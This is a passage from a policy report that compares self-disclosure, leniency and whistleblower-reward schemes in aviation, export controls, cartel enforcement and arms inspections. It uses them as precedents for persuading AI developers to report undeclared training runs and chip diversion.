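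The chemical programme is the closest precedent in this chapter to an amnesty for undeclared AI runs, because the companies had withheld information about risks to other people. It shows that fixed terms can bring in a great deal of such information. Nobody knows how many studies were withheld, so the share that companies submitted is unknown, and the number of studies is a poor measure of how much danger they revealed. The companies also had an easier task than AI developers would, because they could meet their duty by finding and submitting existing studies, while a developer that never tested its model would have no results to submit.

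### The aircraft that kept flying

A company can fix a missed deadline for a study by sending it in, but some violations remain dangerous until the company changes what it is doing. Aviation regulators deal with many of these. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has had a reporting programme for safety incidents since 1975, and the space agency NASA also takes part. As Toffel and Short note, Congress's audit agency found in 2004 that neither the FAA nor NASA had a formal national evaluation of the programme's effectiveness.

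The FAA's separate voluntary disclosure programme is for airlines and other aviation companies that have broken a rule. A company must report the violation before the FAA learns of it by other means. The agency closes the case with a letter instead of a fine if the violation was inadvertent, the company stopped it on discovery, and the FAA accepts a lasting remedy.

In March 2007 Southwest Airlines discovered that it had missed compulsory checks for cracks in the fuselages of 46 Boeing 737s. It had flown these aircraft on almost 60,000 flights since the previous June. The airline disclosed the problem to the FAA but flew the aircraft for about another week, making some 1,450 more flights while it caught up with the checks. An FAA supervisor allowed this, although the disclosure programme required the airline to have stopped the violation. Mechanics found cracks in six of the aircraft.

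Two FAA inspectors later took their concerns to Congress. In March 2008 the FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and the airline settled for $7.5 million a year later. The case shows that a rule requiring companies to stop a violation after disclosing it isn't enough if the official who receives the disclosure can ignore the rule. A single case can't show how often companies continue a violation they have disclosed.

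Regulators should therefore grant relief only if the violation has stopped, and someone other than the developer's usual contact at the regulator should confirm that it has. An undeclared AI training run may have finished months earlier, but the violation continues if the developer is still offering the unassessed model to customers or storing it without proper protection against theft.

The regulator could require the developer to secure the model and restrict its use within days, and allow longer for the full assessment. It would confirm the waiver only after checking both. The restriction on use is the hold on deployment considered earlier, and it makes coming forward more burdensome. Southwest would have faced a similar burden if it had grounded 46 aircraft at once. An AI regulator could reduce the burden by allowing limited uses it considered safe in the meantime.

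## Have export-control disclosures reached the diversion of AI chips?

Evidence from export controls is closer to AI because the controls cover the chips used to train large models. American law requires a licence to send certain goods to certain countries or customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces these rules, has an Entity List of foreign organisations that exporters can't supply without a licence, including the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC. BIS offers lower fines to companies that report their own violations. Chips diverted past the controls could give a hidden AI project computing capacity that no regulator knows about, so it matters whether this offer has persuaded anyone diverting them to come forward.

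### What a company files

The current procedure dates from September 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024). The rule sorts disclosures into two tracks. For a minor violation, such as an immaterial filing error or records lost in a flood, the company sends a short description and can combine a quarter's violations in one submission. BIS generally replies within 60 days with either a notice that it will take no action or a warning letter.

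A significant violation is one with an aggravating factor. The company sends a brief notification as soon as possible after discovering it. It then has 180 days to review its exports and file a full account. If it meets the deadline, BIS treats everything in the account as disclosed on the date of the first notification, including violations that the notification didn't mention. A company therefore doesn't lose credit by reporting before it knows the full extent of the problem. BIS can grant more time, and may require interim corrective measures in return.

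A similar procedure would help an AI developer that wasn't sure how to count its synthetic data, because it could notify the regulator at once and finish the calculation later. But the developer would have to secure the model without waiting 180 days.

### Fines and the cost of silence

Unless BIS considers a case egregious, the starting point for a fine is now up to half the value of the goods if the company disclosed the violation, and up to the full value if it didn't. Officials then adjust the figure up or down. The legal maximum for each violation is twice the value of the goods or a fixed sum ($364,992 in 2024), whichever is greater.

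The previous guidance capped the starting fine at $125,000 for a disclosed violation and $250,000 for an undisclosed one. BIS thought these amounts were too small to deter violations in large transactions. The caps also gave companies little reason to disclose. Suppose a company has illegally shipped $100 million of goods, and that investigating and correcting the problem will cost it $10 million whether it reports the violation or gets caught. If BIS imposes the highest starting fine in each case, the formula for an AI developer's decision gives these results.

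| Rule | Fine if disclosed | Fine if caught | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old caps | $125,000 | $250,000 | 99% |
| Current guidance | $50 million | $100 million | 55% |
| Current guidance, with the legal maximum for silence | $50 million | $200 million | 29% |

Disclosure now makes sense at a much lower chance of detection, even though the fine for disclosing is 400 times higher. Disclosing still halves the fine, but half of a small fine was not enough to offset the $10 million. The small fines in American AI laws have the same weakness.

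The last row is possible because, under another change in the rule, BIS now treats a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor, a policy it first announced in April 2023. Previously, a company that stayed silent only lost its discount. BIS argues that silence can increase the harm by preventing the government from limiting it. The rule doesn't set an amount for the increase, so the fine could be as high as the legal maximum.

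This provision applies only to a company that has found its violation, so it gives a company worried about violations another reason not to look for them. This matters less for AI developers, which usually know how much compute they have used.

BIS has also made the discount less predictable by removing the percentage reductions that its old guidance listed for some mitigating factors, such as up to 25 per cent for a first violation. It did so because companies had come to assume they were entitled to these reductions. Officials can now fit the fine more closely to the case, but a company has to decide whether to report before it knows how much they will reduce its fine. By contrast, the chemical companies that handed over more than 10,000 studies in the 1990s knew in advance what they would pay for each late study.

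### How many companies come forward?

Most disclosures lead to no fine. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Voluntary Self-Disclosure*, an archived page, reports that 97 per cent of the disclosures received and resolved in the 2005 fiscal year ended without a fine. BIS found no violation in 55 per cent of cases and sent a warning letter in 42 per cent. The law firm Troutman describes a similar pattern more recently.

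Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Disclosure Policy Changes Viewed as Helpful but Questions Remain* (2024) quotes a trade adviser who says he doesn't know many large organisations that risk staying silent about violations. He may well be right about the companies he meets, but a company hiding a violation has little reason to discuss it widely.

According to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, the total number of disclosures had changed little by April 2023, ten months after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the fast track for minor cases. But NYU's *Export Controls Experts Comment on Enhancements to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policies* reports that BIS received nearly 80 per cent more disclosures of potentially serious violations in the 2023 fiscal year than in the year before. BIS's *Commerce Implements Regulatory Changes to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty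 Guidelines* (2024) puts the increase at nearly 30 per cent between the twelve months before BIS announced its new policies and the twelve months after. BIS announced those policies in stages from 2022, so the two figures probably cover different periods.

None of these statements gives the number of disclosures behind the percentages. A rise of 80 per cent could mean 90 serious disclosures instead of 50, or 900 instead of 500. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Annual Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year records 455 warning letters, 53 completed administrative cases and 65 criminal convictions, but its enforcement summary has no figure for disclosures. These sources don't contain enough information to calculate the share of disclosures that BIS considers significant.

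It is also hard to know how much of the increase the new policies caused. In October 2022, as the 2023 fiscal year began, BIS greatly expanded the licence requirements for AI chips and related technology, so more exports needed a licence and companies had more violations to report. BIS had also begun sorting disclosures into minor and significant ones only a few months earlier, so the comparison with the previous year is less certain.

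### The prosecutors' conditions

BIS can impose fines, but the Justice Department decides whether to bring criminal charges, which require proof that the violation was wilful. On 10 March 2026 the department adopted a single policy on corporate self-disclosure in place of separate ones for its different divisions. Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy*, list four conditions under which it will decline to prosecute a company:

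- the company reports the misconduct voluntarily to the right part of the department
- it cooperates fully with the investigation
- it corrects the problem promptly and appropriately
- no aggravating circumstances justify a prosecution.

The company must also give up its profits from the violation and compensate any victims, as Mayer Brown's *DOJ’s National Security Division Announces First Declination* (2026) explains. In tax terms, the policy forgives the criminal penalty but still requires the company to hand over its gains.

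A company that discloses a violation only to BIS generally gets no credit from the Justice Department, although prosecutors can make exceptions for good-faith disclosures. An AI developer that trained a model on smuggled chips might therefore have to report to the AI regulator, BIS and the Justice Department at about the same time.

### How Bosch was treated

The German engineering company Bosch was the first to benefit from the new policy in an export-control case. Two of its subsidiaries had sold about $72.4 million of motion sensors and car software to Huawei without a licence between September 2020 and September 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) lists 109 violations, which Bosch admitted.

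The goods were made outside the United States, but they needed an American licence under a rule, expanded in August 2020, that covers some foreign products made with equipment based on American technology. A Bosch compliance employee confused this rule with one about the share of American content in a product, and told one of the subsidiaries that its sensors weren't affected. Bosch had more than 400,000 employees, but the American team that advised the group on these controls consisted mainly of two people, one of whom worked on the subject part-time.

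Bosch then missed several warnings. Suppliers told the sensor subsidiary in September 2020 and June 2023 that the rule could cover its sales to Huawei, and the second warning mentioned a $300 million fine against another company for similar sales. Staff signed certificates promising not to supply companies in Huawei's category. They later said they did so because they didn't know Huawei was in it. An AI regulator could ask chip sellers and cloud providers to warn their customers in the same way. This would make it harder for customers to claim ignorance later, although the warnings didn't stop the violations at Bosch.

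BIS reduced Bosch's fine by 50 per cent to $36,184,680, half the value of the goods. The Department of Justice (2026) declined to prosecute on condition that Bosch gave up its pre-tax profits of $11,430,098, but each authority gave credit for part of what Bosch paid the other. Bosch therefore paid $32.6 million to BIS and $3.6 million to the Treasury, which together equal the BIS fine, so giving up the profits did not increase the total. This shows that two authorities can agree on a single total penalty after a disclosure, as a developer with several regulators would need them to do.

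The case is weaker evidence that the policy persuades criminals to come forward. Bosch didn't believe that its mistakes were wilful, and if it was right, it had committed no crime. The Justice Department gave Bosch valuable certainty but may not have forgiven an offence. The department also agreed not to investigate further, so nobody tested Bosch's account in court. The department's letter doesn't protect individuals, and it allows the department to reopen the case if new information changes its assessment.

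### Why the fines are hard to compare

Other companies have received very different fines. Exyte, a German engineering company, disclosed that its Chinese subsidiary had a role in 13 transfers of equipment to an SMIC company. The subsidiary knew who the customer was but, according to BIS, didn't realise that transfers within China needed a licence. *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Exyte paid $1.5 million, compared with a maximum of more than $5 million. Troutman adds that the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries and the semiconductor company Integra had earlier disclosed violations and still paid fines.

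Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, paid a fine of about $252 million in February 2026 for sending machines to SMIC through South Korea without a licence. The fine was the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods, so it included no discount for disclosure. Neither Edwards nor BIS's annual report mentions a disclosure by the company.

In July 2025, Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed to pay BIS $95 million for exports to Chinese organisations on the Entity List. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* reports that the combined civil and criminal settlement also included $45 million in forfeitures. Neither account mentions a voluntary disclosure.

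| Company | Disclosure | Value of the goods | BIS fine | Fine as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries, 2024 | Yes | $17.1 million | $0.5 million | 3% |
| Integra, 2024 | Yes | $6.7 million | $3.3 million | 49% |
| Exyte, 2026 | Yes | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 53% |
| Bosch, 2026 | Yes | $72.4 million | $36.2 million | 50% |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | None mentioned | About $126 million | $252 million | 200% |
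| Cadence, 2025 | None mentioned | Not available | $95 million | Not available |

Disclosure explains only part of the gap between the Bosch and Applied Materials fines in the table. Relative to the value of the goods, Bosch paid a quarter of what Applied Materials did, but the guidance for ordinary cases only halves the starting point for a company that discloses. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as how seriously BIS regarded the conduct. Bosch sold sensors used in smartphones and cars, whereas Applied Materials supplied machines for making chips. According to BIS, Cadence's exports went to organisations critical to China's nuclear weapons modernisation.

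Penalties also varied widely among the companies that disclosed. Relative to the value of the goods, Exyte paid about 18 times as much as GlobalFoundries, a much larger gap than the disclosure discount could produce. Policy changes may explain some of this difference, because GlobalFoundries settled in October 2024, only a month after BIS removed the old caps and before the change of administration. BIS's civil penalties rose from $10 million in 2024 to $108 million in 2025. To measure what disclosure is worth, a researcher would need many pairs of similar violations from the same period, in which one company disclosed and the other didn't.

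Troutman calls Exyte's fine unusual for a company that had disclosed, and suggests that companies may handle more violations internally instead of disclosing them if BIS punishes disclosers more often. An AI regulator's first few cases would similarly show companies what to expect if they disclose.

### The AI-chip cases

The largest known case of alleged AI-chip diversion came from an investigation co-led by BIS, which calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people, including a co-founder and board member of the server manufacturer Super Micro, with conspiring to illegally export $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China. Prosecutors still have to prove the charges, which carry up to 20 years in prison.

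Morrison Foerster describes three smaller cases from 2025. The largest, which the Justice Department announced in December, involved exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. One defendant has pleaded guilty. The other two cases had not gone beyond charges, one against four people linked to a Florida company and the other against two people linked to a California company. Morrison Foerster does not say that any of the accused had come forward themselves.

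The Super Micro servers that were allegedly diverted were worth about 35 times as much as the goods in the Bosch case. The four disclosures in the table covered about $99 million of trade in total, equal to about 4 per cent of the alleged value of this one scheme. Few of the disclosed goods were advanced technology, and none of the accounts describes them as AI chips.

In these cases, companies disclosed mistakes, while investigators found the deliberate diversion. Bosch and Exyte were large businesses with compliance procedures, licences to protect and customers who would care about a criminal conviction. A company like the Californian one in the 2025 charges has little reputation to protect by reporting itself. Its founders set it up 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips concerned, and it was less than three years old when the alleged exports ended.

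However, a compliance department doesn't guarantee disclosure. Applied Materials' in-house trade group decided that assembly work in South Korea was enough to take the machines outside the American rules, but BIS rejected this reasoning. A company that has persuaded itself that its conduct is legal will see nothing to disclose, and neither will an AI developer whose way of counting compute puts it below the threshold.

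The published cases can't prove the pattern. BIS ends most disclosures with a letter and publishes only the total number of letters, so a disclosure about AI chips could be among them. The Justice Department's promise not to prosecute excludes companies with aggravating circumstances, so the cases resolved under it will tend to involve honest mistakes, regardless of who applies. Diverters who never confess become known only if investigators catch them. A disclosure by a supplier or competitor may also have helped start one of the investigations, since BIS gives companies credit for information about other people's violations.

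The Justice Department's policy gives another reason to expect few confessions from deliberate diverters. It protects companies, but the people who arranged the exports can still go to prison. In a case like Bosch's, managers can report an employee's mistake at little personal risk. If the person who would have to approve the disclosure also planned the violation, disclosing it could send them to prison even if the company is spared.

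## Do leniency and rewards for informants reach deliberate concealers?

Price-fixing is a better test than export controls of whether an offer can reach people who deliberately hide a violation. Companies that secretly agree on prices usually know they are breaking the law and take care to leave no trace. Competition authorities still persuade some cartel members to confess through leniency, which gives immunity from fines to the first member that reports the cartel and a smaller reduction or nothing to the others.

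### The race between partners

A lone violator only has to estimate the chance that the authorities will find it, but a cartel member also has to consider whether its partners will turn it in.

Suppose firms A and B have colluded to fix prices, and each faces a fine of €100 million. Without help, the authority has a 10 per cent chance of proving the case. Each firm expects another €30 million of profit if neither reports. The first to report pays no fine, and the other pays its fine in full. If both report on the same day, each has an even chance of being first. The table shows each firm's expected gain or loss in millions of euros.

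| | B stays silent | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | A +20, B +20 | A −100, B 0 |
| A reports | A 0, B −100 | A −50, B −50 |

If A trusts B to stay silent, A should stay silent too, because a gain of 20 is better than nothing. If A expects B to report, A should also report, because an expected loss of 50 is better than a certain loss of 100. With these numbers, A should report once it sees more than a 29 per cent chance that B will. Without leniency, B would have to pay the full fine for a cartel it had reported, so A would have little reason to fear that B would report.

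A greater risk of detection also breaks up the cartel. If a raid raises the authority's chance of proving the case to 60 per cent, mutual silence costs each firm an expected €30 million, and A does better by reporting, whatever B does. Reporting is the better choice whenever that chance is above 30 per cent, but below that, two firms that trust each other can keep the cartel going. *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement* (Zhou, 2016) describes a model by Joseph Harrington with the same pattern, in which cartel members never confess when detection is unlikely and all race to confess when it is likely.

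Motta and Polo (2003), in *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution*, conclude that authorities should offer leniency even after they have opened an investigation. In their model, a firm that has chosen to collude rather than confess has reason to change its mind only if an investigation makes punishment more likely, so an offer that ends when the investigation opens leads no firm to confess.

But lower fines also make collusion cheaper. In Motta and Polo's model, firms can even agree to collude, confess together whenever an investigation opens, and then start colluding again. Motta and Polo find that leniency is still worthwhile for an authority that can't afford to prevent collusion. But if the authority has so little money that it probably couldn't prove its cases, firms don't confess. An AI regulator with only a few investigators could be in that position.

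### What the cartel records show

The United States has offered leniency since 1978. In 1993 it extended the offer to firms that come forward after an investigation has begun, provided the Justice Department can't yet prove its case.

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, used 20 years of American cartel prosecutions to test the effect of leniency. Cartel discoveries rose immediately and then quickly fell back to their earlier level, according to Lapenta (2023), in *The future of leniency programmes*, a background note for the OECD. Miller interprets the rise as better detection and the fall as a sign that companies were forming fewer cartels.

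That interpretation depends on undetected cartels, but researchers observe only the cartels that authorities discover, as Harrington and Chang (2009) point out in *Birth and Death of Cartels*. Suppose 100 cartels exist and the authority finds 10 per cent of them. If a new policy doubles the detection rate to 20 per cent and halves the number of cartels to 50, the authority still finds ten, and the successful policy appears to have had no effect. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty if it judged an amnesty by the number of confessions.

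The European evidence suggests that the terms of the offer matter. The European Commission's first programme, from 1996, let officials decide the size of the reduction in fines. Brenner, whose data ended in 2003, found little evidence that it made cartels less stable. In 2002 the Commission guaranteed full immunity to the first firm to report before an investigation. Zhou found that the share of detected cartels with such an early report nearly tripled after the change, from 24 per cent. De found no significant effect from the same reform, but Zhou's result fits the response to the EPA's chemical programme, which also fixed its terms in advance.

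It is less clear that leniency breaks up cartels that are working well. *Delays in Leniency Application* (Gärtner and Zhou, 2012) examined the timing of the first firm's application in European cases. More than three-quarters of these applications came after the cartel had collapsed, and nearly 40 per cent came at least a year after. More than half came after a dawn raid, the surprise inspection that opens an investigation. A firm can wait because full immunity stays available until a partner reports or the Commission acts.

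Some of these cartels probably collapsed because of the raid rather than on their own. But few first applicants seem to have given up a cartel that was still profitable. AI developers might likewise confess mainly to training runs whose models they had already withdrawn from sale.

More than half of European leniency applications between 1996 and 2014 (184 of 338) came after an investigation had opened. In the United States, the share is 80 to 90 per cent, by one estimate that Zhou cites. The European figure makes leniency look less useful than it is, because one firm's confession can start an investigation and its partners then apply.

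Zhou also finds that opening an investigation didn't change the rate of applications in the market under investigation, which fits poorly with Motta and Polo's theory. This may be because firms that applied after a European raid could generally expect only a partial reduction. The investigation did raise the rate in other markets where one of the same companies was colluding. Of 176 applications from cartels with overlapping members, 78 came within six months of a raid on a related cartel. An investigation of one chip reseller might similarly prompt confessions from developers that had bought from it, even if the developers had never dealt with each other.

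Despite these doubts, some authorities depend heavily on leniency. In a 2017 survey that Lapenta cites, it accounted for about 80 per cent of the cartel cases detected in the EU and 45 to 55 per cent in countries such as Canada and Germany. In 2025, leniency led to all three British cartel cases and two of the Commission's three, according to A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement*. In the Commission's car battery case, the firm with immunity avoided a reported fine of $1.13 billion.

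### Why applications fell

Leniency applications fell by 58 per cent in OECD countries between 2015 and 2021, and by 65 per cent across all 51 jurisdictions that Lapenta examined. Private lawsuits are one suspected cause, because immunity protects a firm from the authority's fine but not from customers' claims for compensation. The firm that confessed is also the easiest to sue, because it rarely appeals and the decision against it becomes final first.

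Governments have tried to limit this cost. In the United States, a leniency applicant pays customers only their actual losses, while other cartel members pay three times as much. EU law restricts an applicant's liability for harm that its partners caused, and keeps its leniency statement out of court.

The evidence that lawsuits caused the decline is weak. Applications fell in most of nine European countries after they made it easier to sue, but in some of them the fall started before the change. Applications fell similarly in the United States, which hadn't changed its rules. In a laboratory experiment by Bodnar and colleagues, people who could face damages claims applied less often, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

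Lapenta offers another explanation that an AI regulator could act on. When confessions keep coming in, an authority may move staff from searching for cartels to processing them. Companies then have less to fear and stop confessing. In a later model by Harrington and Chang, leniency can increase the number of cartels if it draws enough resources away from other enforcement.

Applications have since partly recovered. The OECD (2025) counted 383 in 2023, the most since 2016. More recent OECD figures, which exclude the United States, show a rise of 58 per cent in 2023 and a fall of 20 per cent in 2024. Combined, the yearly changes since 2015 amount to a fall of just over a third by 2024. In October 2024, American and European officials also reported more applications (Vasant and Hirst, 2024, *US, EU cartel enforcers seeing uptick in immunity applications*).

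Damages claims may be less of a deterrent to disclosure for AI developers than for cartel members, because a cartel's customers have overpaid, whereas a missing notification may not have cost anyone money. But a developer that hands over records of its training data could help copyright holders sue it. Keeping disclosure statements out of court, as the EU does for cartels, would reduce that risk.

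### Insiders who report

Whistleblowers can also reveal what a company is hiding. *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026) attributes 3 per cent of competition cases of all kinds in 2025 to whistleblowers and 11 per cent to leniency applicants, although the origin of 29 per cent is unknown. Whistleblowers could matter more for AI, because a developer that trained a model alone has no partner that could report it, but does have staff who could.

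For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew a random sample of 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They used interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields for each case, including what encouraged the person to report and what held them back.

At least 90 per cent of the informants were insiders, most of them mid-level employees or executives. At least 87 per cent seemed to have a moral motive, and at least a third also had a grudge. Money played a part in 27 per cent of cases, although only four people had used a procedure that could have paid them a reward. Employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67 per cent, and reporting damaged the careers of 43 to 57 per cent. These figures are ranges because some information was missing. At least 40 per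 cent had doubted that anyone would act on what they said.

The sample contains only people who succeeded and became well known, so it can't show how they differ from colleagues who kept quiet. Beri and Baker acknowledge this. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, which they attribute partly to their choice of famous cases.

They make ten recommendations for an office that would receive tips about AI:

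- pay informants a large share of the fine, and set fines high enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the law
- ban retaliation, and offer witness protection to people who receive threats of violence
- accept anonymous tips, and secure the office's computers so that informants' names don't leak
- employ enough staff to sort the tips
- publicise the office, build trust in it, and advise people who aren't sure whether they have seen a violation.

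The payments are modelled on those of the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fine. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and paid 47 people. Beri and Baker suggest a higher percentage for AI because an informant may be giving up an unusually well-paid career. But they would keep the reward below the fine, because otherwise a company and an employee could stage a violation and share the profit.

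A percentage reward works only if the fine is large. A 30 per cent reward would be €18 million from the invented developer's €60 million fine, but $300,000 from the $1 million that New York or California can impose for a first violation. The smaller reward may not compensate an engineer who could lose their job and their shares in the company.

### Rewards and protections in law

The US Congress has been considering the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would require the Bureau of Industry and Security to run a reward scheme for people who report illegal chip exports. The Senate passed the bill unanimously, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). The last step listed in Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* is dated 21 May 2026, when the bill was on its way to the House of Representatives.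 A House committee had approved a separate version in April.

The House version would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of any collected fine above $1 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. It would also let them sue employers that retaliate. People who aren't American citizens could claim rewards, which matters because much of the alleged smuggling ran through other countries. Penalties on violators would fund the rewards, according to IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*.

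The bill covers only export violations, so someone who reported an undeclared training run on lawfully bought chips would receive no reward. If an AI law copied the $1 million minimum, a first violation in New York or California would never qualify, because the fine can't exceed that amount.

People who report breaches of AI laws have some protection but no comparable reward. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the European whistleblower directive to them. California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a danger or a breach of the law, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An accountant or data-centre technician who noticed a hidden run would probably have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

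### Who could report a hidden training run?

A hidden run may involve a developer, a company that rents out computing, a chip supplier and the staff of all three. In most cases they don't form a cartel, because only the developer has broken the duty to report. The computing company has usually done nothing unlawful, so it gains nothing from an offer of immunity. A reward might persuade it to speak, but so might a legal duty to report very large customers. A computing company that broke this duty by keeping quiet could benefit from immunity, and the developer would have to worry that the company might confess first.

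When chips are smuggled, the supplier and the developer may both have broken export law, so each has a reason to confess before the other does. But unless export-control officials and prosecutors join the leniency offer, the first to confess to the AI regulator may be prosecuted as a result.

The partners also hold different evidence from cartel members. Motta and Polo assume that any cartel member can prove the whole case, for example with minutes of the meetings. A reseller knows how many chips it delivered but not what the buyer did with them. A computing company can see months of heavy use but may not know whether its customer was training a model. Granting either one immunity would give the regulator a lead, but the regulator would still have to prove the case.

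Deciding whether the developer should be eligible is harder. The EU's 1996 leniency programme denied full immunity to a cartel's ringleaders, but the 2002 version made them eligible unless they had forced others to take part. Excluding an AI developer as a ringleader would be a mistake, because only the developer can secure the model and finish the overdue tests. If a supplier reports first, the regulator could fine the developer and still require it to do both.

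A developer that owns its chips and bought them legally has no other company that could report it to the regulator first, but its own employees might. In the earlier example, the developer would accept a full waiver only if it put the chance of detection at 25 per cent or more. Suppose it thinks the regulator has a 10 per cent chance of finding the run on its own. A 17 per cent chance that an insider will provide proof raises the total to 25 per cent, which makes the waiver worth taking. Nineteen insiders, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of providing proof, would be enough.

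A large training run probably involves more than 19 people, but many of them may not know whether anyone told the regulator about it. Their decisions about informing also aren't independent, because colleagues who hold shares in the company all lose money if it pays a large fine, and those in a covert state project may all fear prison. A developer can also reduce the number who know by splitting the project into secret compartments, although this makes it slower and more expensive.

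Rewards and waivers can also conflict. If an informant is entitled to a percentage of the fine, and the developer reports first and pays no fine, the informant gets nothing. This gives the informant a reason to hurry, which helps the regulator. But if the developer could still claim a full waiver after a tip had arrived, the informant would lose the reward, and few employees would take the risk of reporting. The regulator should stop offering the developer a full waiver once it has a credible tip, or pay informants from a separate fund. It could still offer a smaller reduction in the fine to a developer that then cooperates.

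### Would rewards weaken internal reporting?

Companies often object that rewards encourage staff to go straight to the authorities. An engineer who discovers an honest counting error could tell the compliance department, which might notify the regulator within days. If the engineer tells no one at the company in order to protect a claim to a reward of several million euros, the model may remain unsecured for longer.

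The evidence doesn't settle how often this would happen. Half the people in Beri and Baker's sample made their first report inside the organisation, and at least 83 per cent made their last one outside it. This suggests many go to outsiders after their employer has failed to act. But hardly any could have claimed a reward, so the figures can't show whether money would change that order. Wallmeier's review of experiments, which Beri and Baker cite, finds that rewards make people more likely to report but reaches no clear answer on whether they weaken moral motives.

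A regulator can reduce the problem by treating an informant's claim as if it were filed on the day the informant told the company, as long as the informant contacts the regulator within a few months. The engineer then loses nothing by going to the compliance department first, and the company has a short time to report itself and keep its waiver.

The objection is much weaker when the company's leaders chose to hide the run. An internal report then goes to the people responsible, who can destroy records or try to identify the informant. Employees often can't tell whether a run was left unreported by mistake or hidden deliberately, so the scheme should pay them the same whether they report internally or externally.

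## What happened when owners of hidden weapons were asked to declare them?

An incomplete declaration may not remove the danger, so weapons inspectors want the weapon itself or good evidence that it no longer exists. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty with an unsecured model. A government may also own the hidden weapon or sponsor the covert AI project, and inspectors can't fine or imprison a government.

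Two international bodies receive most such declarations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites under "safeguards agreements", in which countries promise to report their nuclear material and facilities. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks what countries declare under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| Country | Main pressure to disclose | What disclosure spared it | What emerged later |
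|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1993 | Inspectors' suspicions | Nothing, as it had broken no duty by staying silent | No hidden material or sites |
| Libya, 2003 | Sanctions and a seized shipment | Most American sanctions | Earlier nuclear dealings and more chemical weapons |
| South Korea, 2004 | Wider inspections | Referral to the UN Security Council | More uranium work |
| Syria, 2013 | Threat of air strikes | The strikes threatened that year | A production site, storage sites and munitions |

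### South Africa's dismantled bombs

South Africa had built six nuclear devices and part of a seventh when its government decided in November 1989 to stop. It dismantled them, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and revealed the programme in March 1993. The treaty required it to account for its nuclear material but not to describe past weapons work, so South Africa had no violation that needed an amnesty. But the treaty's inspectors had become suspicious because the country held a large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal.

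IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) explains how inspectors tested the declaration. An enrichment plant separates natural uranium into a product rich in the isotope uranium-235 and waste that contains little of it. Together, the product and waste should contain as much uranium-235 as went in. The inspectors found an apparent discrepancy in their first calculation. They returned four times, examined thousands of operating records and reduced the discrepancy to an amount that ordinary uncertainty could explain. They also estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, and the declared amount was consistent with their estimate.

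The inspectors could not check some of the history. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the experimental devices, and officials finished destroying most of the programme's secret documents the day before the announcement. The inspectors found no sign of undeclared facilities, but the IAEA's head spoke of the "impossibility" of making categorical statements in this kind of work.

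### Libya's two declarations

Libya had been breaking its safeguards agreement since the early 1980s. In March 2003 its intelligence service approached Britain and offered to give up the country's unconventional weapons, and Libya publicly renounced them that December.

*Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles*, by Hart and Kile, describes a dispute about why Libya gave up its weapons. American officials credited the invasion of Iraq and the interception of a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in October 2003. Other observers pointed to years of damaging sanctions. Libya made its approach before the invasion, which favours sanctions as the reason it started talking. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Libya's Disarmament and Relations with the United States*, a former American official says that Libya offered in secret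 talks in 1999 to give up its chemical weapons. The seizure of the ship may still have affected how much Libya admitted.

The United States lifted most of its sanctions on Libya during 2004. The IAEA's board formally found that Libya had violated its agreement and reported this to the Security Council "for information purposes only" (Annan, 2004, *Letter dated 11 March 2004 from the Secretary-General*). The board did not ask for punishment, but Libya still had to surrender its equipment and supply the overdue reports, much as a tax amnesty can waive penalties while still collecting the tax owed.

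Libya's first account of its nuclear programme was incomplete. Libya said its dealings with Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani official who ran a nuclear smuggling network, began in 1995. Crail reports in *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* that members of the network contradicted this when they spoke to inspectors, and Libya then admitted to a first contact in 1984. Libya had also left out designs for a plant to separate plutonium. Crail adds that the omissions didn't suggest an attempt to keep a weapons capability.

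IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) uses two grades of confidence for a state's account of its nuclear programme. A statement is "consistent" if it agrees with the inspectors' own findings. It is "not inconsistent" if they have too little information to confirm it but nothing credible contradicts it. Libya's account of its programme as a whole got the weaker grade. An AI regulator could grade a developer's account of an old training run in the same way, rather than simply accepting or rejecting it.

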